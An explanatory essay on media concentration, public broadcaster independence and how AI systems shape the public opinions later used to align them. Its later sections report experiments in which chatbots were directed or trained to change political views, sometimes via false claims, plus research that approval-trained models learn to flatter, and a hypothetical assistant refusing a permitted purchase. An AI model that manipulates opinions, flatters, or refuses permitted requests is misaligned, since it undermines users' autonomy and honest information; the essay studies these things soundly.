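Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, which adds up the squares of all market shares. If four news outlets have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

A monopoly would score 10,000, and a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated under the 2023 American merger guidelines. If the two smallest outlets merged, the index would rise to 3,400.

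American media looked harmless by this measure. *Media Power* (Prat, 2015) cites scores of 545 for radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers. But these scores treat each medium as a separate market, and market shares do not show whether the same people use several outlets.

Two invented towns show why that matters. Each has 80 people, of whom 40 use outlet A, 30 use B, 20 use C and 10 use D. The outlets therefore have the market shares given above, and both towns score 3,000. In the first town, 40 people use only A, 10 only B, 10 only D, and 20 use both B and C. In the second, 20 people use only A, 30 only B, 10 only D, and 20 use both A and C.

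Prat would give each outlet an *attention share*. If someone uses two outlets, each gets half of that person's attention, and an outlet's attention share is its average across everybody.

| Outlet | Market share in both towns | Attention share, first town | Attention share, second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 37.5% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 37.5% |
| C | 20% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| D | 10% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

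Outlet A is more dangerous in the first town because nobody who uses it hears from anyone else.

Prat defines an outlet's power as the largest lead it could wipe out in an election. Suppose that a candidate would win a share *s* of the vote if all coverage were honest, and that an outlet with attention share *a* turns against her. In the worst case she loses that fraction of her voters and keeps (1 − a)s. The result is a tie when this equals one half, so s = 1/[2(1 − a)]. Her lead under honest coverage would have been s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, which gives

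power = a / (1 − a)

In the second town, A's power is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, enough to turn an 80–20 result into a tie. In the first town, A's power is 1, so it could force a tie even if everyone would otherwise have voted against its candidate.

These are upper limits, because they assume that every voter believes biased news and that rival outlets don't respond. Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, also consider what happens when only a share *v* of voters is naive, which changes the formula to va/(1 − va). If a quarter of voters are naive, A's power falls to 0.14 in the first town and 0.10 in the second. Prat used the estimated effect of Fox News on voters to set this share, which implied that about 91% of voters were immune. Even so, News Corp, which owned Fox at the time, had a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election.

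Kennedy and Prat applied the measure to an online survey of 72,000 people in 36 countries. In the average country in 2017, the most powerful news organization had about 12% of people's attention. In Britain, where attention was most concentrated, the BBC had 34%. The survey did not ask how long people spent with each source, so these figures are rough.

British regulators used similar figures when Rupert Murdoch's company 21st Century Fox tried to buy Sky. The European Commission saw no threat to competition. But Britain's competition authority calculated that Sky and Murdoch's newspapers would together have about 10% of attention to news, and recommended allowing the deal only if Fox gave up Sky News. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, the authority was less worried about the BBC, despite its larger share, because the BBC is constrained to be impartial. An attention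 share shows how much harm an owner could do, but it doesn't measure the owner's motives or the constraints on them.

Concentrated media ownership also makes it cheaper for a government to buy silence. Suppose a scandal is worth €1 million to an owner who reports it alone. Each owner will want that much to keep quiet, because they would have the story to themselves if the others stayed silent. Silencing two owners then costs €2 million, and silencing 20 costs €20 million. In a comparison that Prat cites, political leaders stayed in office for about five years on average where the top five newspapers had less than 75% of the audience, and more than ten years where those newspapers had a larger share. But long-serving leaders also have more time to help friends buy newspapers, so the comparison does not show whether the concentration or the long tenure came first.

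### The 2026 Media Pluralism Monitor

CMPF's *Media Pluralism Monitor* is a broader measure that combines about 200 variables into 20 indicators and a risk score for each country. In the edition released on 29 June 2026, the EU average was 49%, with Sweden at 26% and Germany at 30%, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026). EDMO's *Media Pluralism, Media Freedom, and Media Literacy in Bulgaria and Romania* identifies Malta (71%) and Hungary (75%) as high-risk cases. Across Europe, the two indicators for market concentration, for news providers and for digital platforms, showed the highest risks.

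CMPF's *Hungary 2026* (2026) gives Hungary 69% for fundamental protection, 85% for market plurality, 80% for political independence and 66% for social inclusiveness. The overall score is the simple average of these four, so government control of the news counts no more than social inclusiveness, which includes subtitles and media literacy. The score mainly describes the media under Orbán, so it does not show whether his successors have improved them. The Monitor also does not measure what audiences believe.

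### What viewers learn from public broadcasters

Supporters of public broadcasting argue that it provides serious news that advertisers will not pay for. James Curran and colleagues (2009) compared knowledge of public affairs in Denmark, Finland, Britain and the United States. Only 37% of Americans could identify the Kyoto accords as a climate treaty, compared with more than 60% in each of the other countries, though the countries also differ in their schools and much else. In later work, Toril Aalberg and Curran found that Europeans who took no interest in politics were still fairly well informed if their country had a strong public broadcaster, whereas uninterested Americans knew very little. One likely reason is that news shown during an evening's entertainment reaches people who weren't looking for it.

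Comparing people within one country avoids some of these national differences but risks selection bias, because people who already know more may prefer the public channel. Soroka, Andrew and colleagues (2012), in *Auntie Knows Best?*, tried to reduce this bias using online surveys from six countries. They estimated how likely each person was to watch public television news at least five days a week, given their age, education, interest in the news and use of other media. They then compared the knowledge of regular viewers with that of people who were about as likely to watch that often but did not.

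Regular viewers of public news knew more than others in Norway and, to a lesser degree, in Canada and Japan. In all three countries, the gain was larger than for commercial news. In Britain, regular BBC viewers knew more than others, while regular viewers of the commercial channel ITV knew less. In South Korea, the kind of news people watched made little difference, and in Italy, regular viewers of public news knew slightly less.

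This method can only correct for differences that the survey measured. BBC viewers also did better on questions about sport and celebrities, which suggests that some of them were better informed to begin with. Soroka and colleagues cite a Norwegian study by Anders Todal Jenssen that followed the same people over time and found public news no more informative than commercial news, although Norway had one of the largest gaps in their own results. They claim to have removed only some of the selection problem, which seems right.

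The advantage of public news was largest where broadcasters had strong legal independence and relied mainly on public money. Italy's public broadcaster was the least independent of the six. Six countries are too few for a statistical test, but the pattern is plausible because a broadcaster that depends on advertising has to compete for the same audience as its commercial rivals.

People who use few news sources may benefit less from public broadcasting. Kennedy and Prat found no evidence that it systematically reduces inequality in how many sources people use, and its viewers were less likely than those of commercial broadcasters to come from groups that use few sources. More knowledge also does not make opinion independent, since Zaller's model implies that even an impartial broadcaster may spread leaders' consensus to the public.

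### Who controls the public broadcaster

A public broadcaster has no private owner, but politicians usually set its income and choose at least some of its board. They can then use it to shape voters' opinions of them, which creates a second circularity within the first. Ruben Durante and Brian Knight (2012) found that Italy's main public channel gave more time to the right after Silvio Berlusconi won the 2001 election. Some left-wing viewers switched to another public channel, which only partly offset the change. In Hungary under Orbán, according to CMPF, former employees of the public broadcaster testified that supervisors had ordered them to discredit the opposition. The governing party had nominated every member of the regulator, the Media Council.

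One safeguard is to fix funding several years ahead, so that broadcasters don't have to please politicians before every budget. The US Congress used to approve money for public broadcasting two years in advance. In July 2025 it cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved, after President Trump accused the broadcasters of bias. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed the money, began to close the next month, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026. The national radio network NPR survived because it got only about 1% of its budget directly from the corporation, but many rural stations depended much more on the corporation's money. Soroka and colleagues' results favour broadcasters that rely on public money, but these broadcasters also lose the most when a government withdraws it.

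The British government changed a multi-year funding settlement for the BBC without cancelling it. In 2022 it froze the licence fee, which funds most of the BBC, for two years and promised to raise it with inflation after that. In 2023 it switched to a different measure of inflation, which cut the first rise from about 9% to 6.7%. The BBC's charter protects its independence but expires at the end of 2027, so the BBC must negotiate its future with the government it reports on.

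British ministers also have a large say in choosing the BBC's chair and four of the other 13 board members. One chair, Richard Sharp, resigned in 2023 because he had not fully disclosed his part in arranging a loan for Boris Johnson, the prime minister who had chosen him. In November 2025 the BBC's director-general and its head of news resigned over a misleading edit of a Donald Trump speech. Some critics blamed pressure from Robbie Gibb, a board member who had been communications director to a Conservative prime minister. The error was real, so it is hard to tell how much the resignations were due to proper accountability and how much to political pressure.

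Hungary is now trying to rebuild the independence of its public media by law. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a case against Orbán's government that covered public media, ownership, state advertising and the regulator, as described in the International Press Institute's *Hungary* (2025). After the change of government, parliament passed a reform on 23 June 2026 by 145 votes to 39. The reform, described in Infostart's *Megszavazta az Országgyűlés* (2026), places two new companies, one for radio and television and one for the news agency MTI, under a nine-member board. Governing parties nominate three members, opposition parties three, and professional media organizations three. Nobody who held party office in the previous five years may serve. The board selects the companies' chief executives by open competition, and from 2028 parliament will set their budgets for three years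 at a time.

Neither side's nominees can form a majority, so the professional members will often have the deciding votes. But these members serve for only two years, compared with up to four for the others, so whoever controls their nomination can replace them more often. A three-year budget also offers limited protection from a government with two-thirds of the seats in parliament.

Hungary's public media reform began with an act of political control. The directors' terms ended on 27 June, the day after the law appeared in the official gazette, according to ta3's *Radikálna reforma v Maďarsku prešla* (2026). Avaz's *Nova vlast u Mađarskoj najavila promjene u javnim medijima* explains that the bill put the culture minister in charge until competitions produced new directors. The Media Freedom Act allows early dismissal only in exceptional cases, to stop new governments from replacing the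 management. Hungary's government could fairly reply that protecting the old directors would have preserved Orbán's control, but any new government can say this about its predecessor's appointees. An observer should therefore judge the reform by how soon the minister gives up control. In early November, Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) still described the media as independent on paper only, and said the reform centralized control and could cut up to 160 jobs.

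Germany gives public broadcasters stronger protection against the government of the day. In 2014 the Constitutional Court limited politicians and others close to the state to a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a national public broadcaster. An independent commission calculates how much money public broadcasters need, and the 16 states may reject its figure only for narrow reasons. When Saxony-Anhalt blocked an increase of 86 cents a month, the court imposed it in 2021. The states again failed to approve a recommended increase for 2025, and the broadcasters went back to court.

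All this depends on judges whom politicians choose. In December 2024, with Hungary and Poland in mind, German legislators wrote the court's size and its judges' single 12-year terms into the constitution. But the requirement that judges be elected by a two-thirds majority remains in ordinary law, which a simple majority can change.

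## How AI systems shape the opinions used to align them

Media law deals with owners and governments that try to influence the public. AI developers can influence the public too, through chatbots and writing tools. They also use people's opinions to set a system's *alignment target*, the values, preferences or rules they train it to follow. A developer can therefore align a system with opinions that its own products have influenced.

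### Learning from ratings

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text from huge collections of documents. Developers then turn them into assistants, most often through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. First, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Next, a second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly.

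The scores typically follow a formula like this, where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B:

share of people who prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a cautious answer about rent control to an enthusiastic one. The cautious answer scores 0.41 higher. If 70% prefer it, it scores 0.85 higher, and training favours it more strongly. If those extra raters changed their minds because of what chatbots told them about rent control, the assistant is learning from opinions that AI helped to form.

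RLHF gets models to produce more answers that users like and fewer harmful ones. It is harder to say whose opinions it passes on, because the raters have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and students, and a single score averages conflicting views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries said they wanted from AI. Truthfulness came first, with 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, others expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. The replies averaged 40 words, and the researchers treat them as whatever came to mind first, which probably depended on recent media coverage and people's familiarity with AI. Zaller and Feldman described ordinary survey answers similarly.

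### Choosing the raters

One way to make ratings more representative is to choose the raters by lot, like the members of a mini-public. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) started with 1,394 people who had chatted with various models and rated the answers. From these they drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched American adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They trained one copy of a small language model on the panel's ratings, another on everybody's, and a third on everybody's with each person given a weight equal to their chance of being drawn.

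An AI judge compared the models' answers to 3,000 questions, using 75 principles from an earlier American public input exercise. It preferred the panel's model to the model trained on everybody in 61.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The weighted model won only 52.0% of its comparisons.

The choice of raters therefore affected how the model behaved, but demographic balance may explain little of the difference. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted method's training objective equals the average objective over all the panels they could have drawn, so if balance were the main cause, both methods should have done about equally well. They drew only one panel, and its result may have been due to chance. The panel's model was also trained on each comparison about 20 times, compared with twice for the full pool, although the ranking did not change when they trained the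 panel's model for fewer steps. Only 56 of the 145 people on the panel described as American were recorded as being in the United States.

### Asking the public for rules

Developers can also ask people what rules a system should follow. Anthropic did so in 2023, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them, which produced the 75 principles that Sana and colleagues later used. Anthropic trained an experimental model on these principles. Saffron Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed about as well on language and mathematics. The project also had a small effect on a product, because Anthropic later adopted one of its principles, on disability rights, for the Claude 3 models.

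OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked four responses to each of several prompts. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its systems should behave. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time, a rate that would be easier to interpret alongside how often two participants agreed with each other. Disagreements between the model and the participants clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested and rejected or postponed others.

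OpenAI chose the prompts and used AI to generate all four responses that participants ranked, though participants could also explain their rankings and write their own criteria. The model that applied the Spec had already been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI acknowledges probably affected how it interpreted the rules. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

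The survey changed the text of the Spec, but OpenAI did not measure whether the amendments changed a model. They probably had some effect, because OpenAI uses the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The effect of a few amendments would be hard to detect, however. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that OpenAI's models had come to follow the Spec much more closely, and credits most of this to better training rather than to changes in the rules.

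Both exercises asked people about the behaviour of a system the company had already decided to build. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the public could also have a say earlier, for example on which data to use or whether to use AI for a given purpose at all. A small number of people currently make most of these choices.

### Chatbots that argue

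Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics. The evidence on whether such conversations change people's minds comes mainly from experiments in which researchers told a chatbot to persuade people.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), adults in Britain rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The study included more than 91,000 persuasive conversations on 707 issues. The most persuasive model in its ordinary form, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

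Using personal information to tailor arguments to each person, which many people have worried about, increased AI's persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The developer's training choices also mattered a great deal, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

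The researchers also trained models to persuade. They trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring reply. This added 2.3 points for small and large open models. The method closely resembles RLHF, except that the second model predicts changes in people's opinions instead of their approval. A developer that can train a system to satisfy people's preferences therefore already has most of the tools for training it to change those preferences.

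*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, some of whom could win prizes of up to £1,000. Both the AI and the humans argued by text with members of the public about British policy. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved people's views on the same 100-point scale, compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political.

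| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, who chose the issues with their colleagues and prepared them in advance. The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell when claims were false.

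This gives the objection from *tainted origin* a good deal of force, since people can leave such a conversation with a new opinion that rests partly on errors. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so developers who trained a chatbot on users' ratings of how much they had learned could end up rewarding it for confident falsehoods.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the same people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to do much lasting harm or good. But someone who uses a chatbot every week may hear similar arguments many times, and these experiments do not show the effect of that repetition.

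Voters' choice of candidate is harder to change than their views on policy. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans took part in the summer of 2024. After about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump, supporters of Kamala Harris moved almost four points out of 100 towards him, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. That is more than the usual effect of television-style advertising, and roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to notes on *Persuading voters*.

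Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign. People in all these experiments were also paid to take part, whereas voters can leave the conversation. Most chatbots are not instructed to persuade anyone. The results show how AI can affect opinions when someone directs it to, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary use.

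### Writing tools that lean one way

AI can also affect people's opinions when they haven't asked it to argue. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards both moved towards that side.

The assistant in that experiment was biased by design. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal et al., 2026) tested whether ordinary models favor one side even when told to keep the user's voice and meaning. Nine models from five families received human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and feminism. The models either improved an existing post or turned an argument into a new one.

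The researchers measured the bias with five text classifiers, programs that score a text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts that people have labelled. The bias is the score after editing minus the score before. In the main analysis, they dropped any edit that reversed the writer's position, because few users would post it.

Every model introduced biases when editing posts, and these were similar across model families. Google's Gemma, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism. The opinions a model gave when asked were a poor guide to how it would edit, with a correlation of only 0.41. The models wrote favourably about atheism themselves, but edited other people's posts against it.

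Some of the bias may come from tone. Gemma's edits made posts score as more favourable to both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which doesn't look like a consistent political view. Editing may simply make posts more upbeat, or the classifiers may score upbeat writing as support. But adding an ideological viewpoint to a model's instructions moved the scores in the expected direction, so the classifiers were detecting more than tone.

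### How a small bias could grow

A slight change to one post hardly matters, but the same tool may edit posts that millions of people read. Tsirtsis and colleagues represent this with a model in which people repeatedly adjust their opinions to what others appear to think. In its simplest form, it has two equations:

perceived opinion = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average perceived opinion of friends

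Here *m* is the share of a writer's opinion that survives editing, and *ν* is the opinion towards which the AI pulls every post. The weight people keep on their own starting opinion, *λ*, measures how stubborn they are. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the average opinion eventually shifts by

one-off bias × (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

The one-off bias is the average change the AI would make by editing everyone's starting opinion once, which equals (1 − m) × (ν − average starting opinion).

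Suppose that the average starting opinion is 0.4, the AI pulls towards 0.8, and 90% of each writer's opinion survives (m = 0.9). The one-off bias is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. With λ = 0.3, the average shift is

0.04 × 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.04 × 1.89 = 0.076

so opinion settles at about 0.476. It gets there in steps. People first see posts that average 0.44 and move to 0.428. Their next posts start from 0.428, the AI pulls these towards 0.8 as well, and opinion goes to 0.446, then 0.457, and so on. Nobody reads a post that differs much from what its author thinks.

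The result depends heavily on stubbornness:

| Weight on own starting opinion (λ) | Multiplier | Final shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.036 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.076 |
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.189 |

Stubborn people dampen the AI's bias, while people who mostly follow their friends amplify it. In the first section's two-equation model, rulers influence opinion through policy, whereas here the AI influences it through what people seem to be saying to each other.

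The researchers then ran simulations using the real connections among about 80,000 Twitter users, and modelled the AI's edits on those Gemma had made to actual posts. The users' opinions and stubbornness were invented. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts on abortion, the largest shift in average opinion across many settings was 8.9 times the one-off bias. That shift may still be small if the one-off bias was tiny. The AI had the most effect when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the slightly smaller side.

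This part of the study simulated changes in opinion rather than measuring them in real people. The simulation assumes that users accept every edit and that readers respond to edited posts as they would to sincere ones. It could also understate the effect because it leaves out changes in the writer's own view, which Jakesch and colleagues found a writing assistant can cause.

### One line in Grok's instructions

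Biases like Gemma's may be accidents of training, but a platform can also create bias through the instructions it gives a model. X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the chatbot Grok gives background on posts. X had published Grok's instructions for this feature, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce it. They ran it five times on each of 78 posts, 39 supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, and had another AI model classify the 1,170 claims Grok produced.

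Grok supported writers who opposed abortion rights more often than writers who favoured them. When a post favoured abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with the writer and 10% disagreed. When a post opposed them, a majority agreed and 4% disagreed. After allowing for repeated measurements, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a post against abortion rights than one in favour, though the true difference could be anywhere from 9 to 38 points.

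The researchers then removed each of X's four guidelines, one at a time. Most of the difference came from one, which told Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular views.) Without it, the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so we can't conclude that X meant to favour one side. The posts dated from 2016, covered a single topic, and may not resemble what people read on X now. The researchers didn't test whether Grok's explanations changed any reader's mind. But the audit shows that a company can change the slant of millions of explanations by editing a sentence, which is a cheaper form of *control by an interested agent* than buying a newspaper. Outsiders could trace the cause only because X had made its instructions public.

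### Back to training

For opinion to travel all the way round the loop, each link has to hold:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People's ratings change how a model behaves | Measured |
| Public-input exercises change a company's rules | Documented by OpenAI, which did not measure the effect on a model |
| A chatbot told to persuade changes political opinions | Measured; most of the effect fades within months |
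| AI editing changes the slant of people's posts | Measured with text classifiers |
| Slanted posts change opinion across a network | Inferred from a mathematical model and simulations |
| People whose opinions AI has changed then rate AI answers differently | Inferred |

None of these studies tracks the same opinions through the whole loop, from being changed by an AI system to being used to train one. It is plausible that changed opinions would affect training, because someone who has come to favour rent control will probably judge answers about it differently. But the persuasion experiments measured opinions on British policies and candidates, not on how AI should behave, and their participants did not go on to train a model. People's views about what they want from a chatbot may also be firmer, and so harder to change, than their views on policies they rarely think about.

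Tsirtsis and colleagues keep the AI fixed while opinions change, so their results cannot show what happens when a developer retrains it. They cite a mathematical model by Jiduan Wu, Rediet Abebe and Celestine Mendler-Dünner (2026) in which an AI system's predictions influence opinions that are later used to retrain it.

Extending the worked example shows why the step matters. Suppose opinion has moved from 0.4 to 0.476, and the developer surveys the public and resets the AI to pull towards 0.476 instead of 0.8. If people still put weight on their starting opinion of 0.4, the average falls to 0.414, and a second survey and reset lowers it to 0.403. In this case, retraining on public opinion removes nearly all of the AI's influence.

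It works only because people remember what they used to think. If they come to treat 0.476 as their starting point, or if a new generation grows up with it, opinion stays at 0.476 and so does the AI. Public opinion would then no longer be an independent check on the AI. An auditor who compared the two would find an exact match and no bias, even though opinion would have stayed at 0.4 if the AI had never edited a post.

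## Which democratic answers carry over to AI

Political theorists designed the answers in earlier sections for parties, governments and newspapers. Each answer works only under some condition, such as the presence of rivals who disagree, so it can help with AI only if that condition holds there too.

### How a developer differs from a party

When a party campaigns for a policy, others usually measure the result, and an independent pollster can contradict the party's claims about what the public wants. An AI developer can both influence what people want and measure it. OpenAI surveyed people about how chatbots should behave while hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, including its own. Orbán's government had a similar advantage when it campaigned in a vote that it also counted.

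Conversations with a chatbot are also private. Any Hungarian could watch the car-boot video, so opponents could mock it. A chatbot can give each user a different argument, and opponents can't rebut claims they don't know it has made.

Users also cannot vote a model out. They can stop using it, but that leaves it unchanged for everyone else, and they will still read posts it has edited for other people.

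In one respect, though, an AI system is easier to hold to account than a party. Nobody can rerun the Hungarian campaign without the video to see who would have voted differently, but Tsirtsis and colleagues reran Grok without each of X's four guidelines in turn and found that each had its own effect. For example, the guideline asking only for context and backstory made neutral claims more common, while the one asking for scientific studies made them less common.

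Bachmann and colleagues suggest treating a finished AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one result. An auditor can then ask how the result changes when the preferences do. With a small model, the auditor could train two copies on opposite ratings. Comparing them would give direct evidence of responsiveness, which nobody could offer for Hungary's vote. For the largest models, only the developer is likely to have the access and money to run this test. Developers can also change a model within days, so they can correct errors quickly, but an audit may describe a system no longer in use.

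### Competition

Competition between parties limits each party's influence when rivals pull opinion in different directions and can gain by opposing one another. AI developers compete for customers, but their models have similar biases. Tsirtsis and colleagues think this may be because the models learn from much the same internet data. If so, a user who switches chatbots may get the same slant.

Developers also have less reason than parties to attack each other's errors, because they compete for users' approval. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite research showing that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, so models trained on approval learn to flatter. This competition could limit a developer's power to move everyone in one direction, but it would do so by giving users more of what they already believe. It would not supply the opposing argument that voters can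 hear from a rival party.

Having several AI systems to choose from does help with a different problem, coercion. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) imagine an assistant that refuses to buy meat because its rules forbid it. Its user is not being coerced if another assistant will buy the meat, or if shopping without one is easy. But if everyone had to shop through that assistant, its makers would be forcing their values on people who don't share them.

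When an AI refuses a request, the user notices, knows what she wanted, and can go elsewhere to get it. An edit that makes her post slightly more favourable to gun control gives her no reason to leave. Choice therefore protects people better against an AI that blocks their wishes than against one that gradually changes those wishes.

### Deliberation and the Habermas Machine

Deliberation can improve opinions if people hear opposing arguments in a forum that no interested party steers. Language models could make such forums much cheaper, because they can read and summarize thousands of contributions in seconds. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which researchers led by Google DeepMind described in 2024 and named after the philosopher.

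*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later review by some of the system's builders, explains the procedure. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts, for example, 32 statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predicted rankings like votes in an election. Members then rank the leading statements themselves, write criticisms of the winner, and choose between that statement and a revised one. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

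The result depends on how the system counts these simulated votes. Suppose the second model predicts how strongly five people would agree with two drafts, on a scale from 0 to 10. Four people would give the first draft 9 and the fifth would give it 1, while all five would give the second draft 6. The first draft wins on average agreement, by 7.4 to 6, but the second wins if the rule is to maximize the lowest score. An earlier system from 2022 compared rules of both kinds. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, partly because people can gain an advantage under score-based rules by exaggerating. On rankings, the first draft wins by four votes to one.

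*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a little over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more. The simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, so the machine's success did not depend only on fluent writing.

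The 56% preference for the AI mediator is a modest lead over human mediators, and Tessler and colleagues themselves attach more importance to speed and scale. The reduction in disagreement is harder to interpret. On some questions, separate groups moved in the same direction. One side may have had the better arguments, but a mediator that leaned slightly towards that side could produce the same pattern. Giving the same opinions to mediators from several developers would help distinguish these explanations, unless all the mediators shared the same bias.

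Critics have since questioned the machine's aim as well as its accuracy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because he did not want discussion organized to produce agreement. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the training data, the target and the counting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The example of the two drafts supports this, since somebody had to choose the counting rule before anyone wrote an opinion.

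The procedure also removes much of what Manin valued in debate. Participants send their opinions to the machine and read a statement of what they share, so they may never hear the best argument against their own view. The designers could have the machine present the strongest disagreement next to the common ground.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they already distrusted the technology. A forum on how to govern AI would therefore tend to lose the people with the most objections to AI if it used AI itself.

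In the Habermas Machine, participants rank the statements themselves, and anyone can inspect the counting rule. These safeguards limit how far the machine can steer a group, but participants can only choose among statements that it wrote. Tessler and colleagues accept that the models' opacity can undermine the legitimacy of the result, and call for tools that continuously check whether statements follow fairly from what people wrote.

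### Undistorted communication

Habermas's own test was whether people can question what someone tells them and get an honest answer. A chatbot does well on the first part. The residents in the earlier example might get one meeting with the environment minister about their tap water, but they could ask a chatbot for measurements, sources and objections as often as they liked.

An AI system's answers still have to be true and sincere. Kazeev and Phan define an honest AI system partly as one that doesn't produce statements that are false or misleading according to its own internal probabilities. They propose testing this by rewording a question in slanted ways and checking whether the model's stated confidence still matches those probabilities. If that confidence rises when the user seems to want reassurance, the model is probably optimizing for approval.

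A model could pass that test and still serve a hidden purpose. If a developer tells it to win support for a policy using only accurate facts, each statement may match the model's internal estimates. The developer is acting strategically but is absent from the conversation, so the user cannot question them about it. Habermas's condition therefore requires people to know what instructions the model is following. X's publication of Grok's instructions met part of this requirement, but it would not have revealed a bias that came from training.

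### Polling

Better polling methods, such as randomized order and split-ballot tests, carry over easily to surveys about AI, and independent researchers can repeat a developer's survey to check the result. But as with political polls, none of this removes any influence the sponsor had on respondents' opinions before the survey.

New tools let people answer in their own words. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) reviews online platforms such as Polis, where participants write statements and vote on each other's. The software looks for statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree, on the assumption that these best represent the group. Newer systems use language models to summarize everyone's contributions.

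Looking for agreement across opposing camps makes sense when each camp has reached its view separately, but it could be badly misleading if both camps use the same AI. Suppose chatbots have made both supporters and opponents of nuclear power slightly more favourable to it. A mildly favourable statement may now appeal to both sides, and software that looks for agreement would present the chatbots' influence as common ground.

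Revel and Pénigaud do not think any method can find a collective will that exists independently of how people are asked. They compare the results to a compass, which suggests a direction, and warn against treating them as binding or using them to justify a decision after the fact. That is sensible advice for a government or developer that reads such a summary, but the results are a useful guide only if nobody has distorted them.

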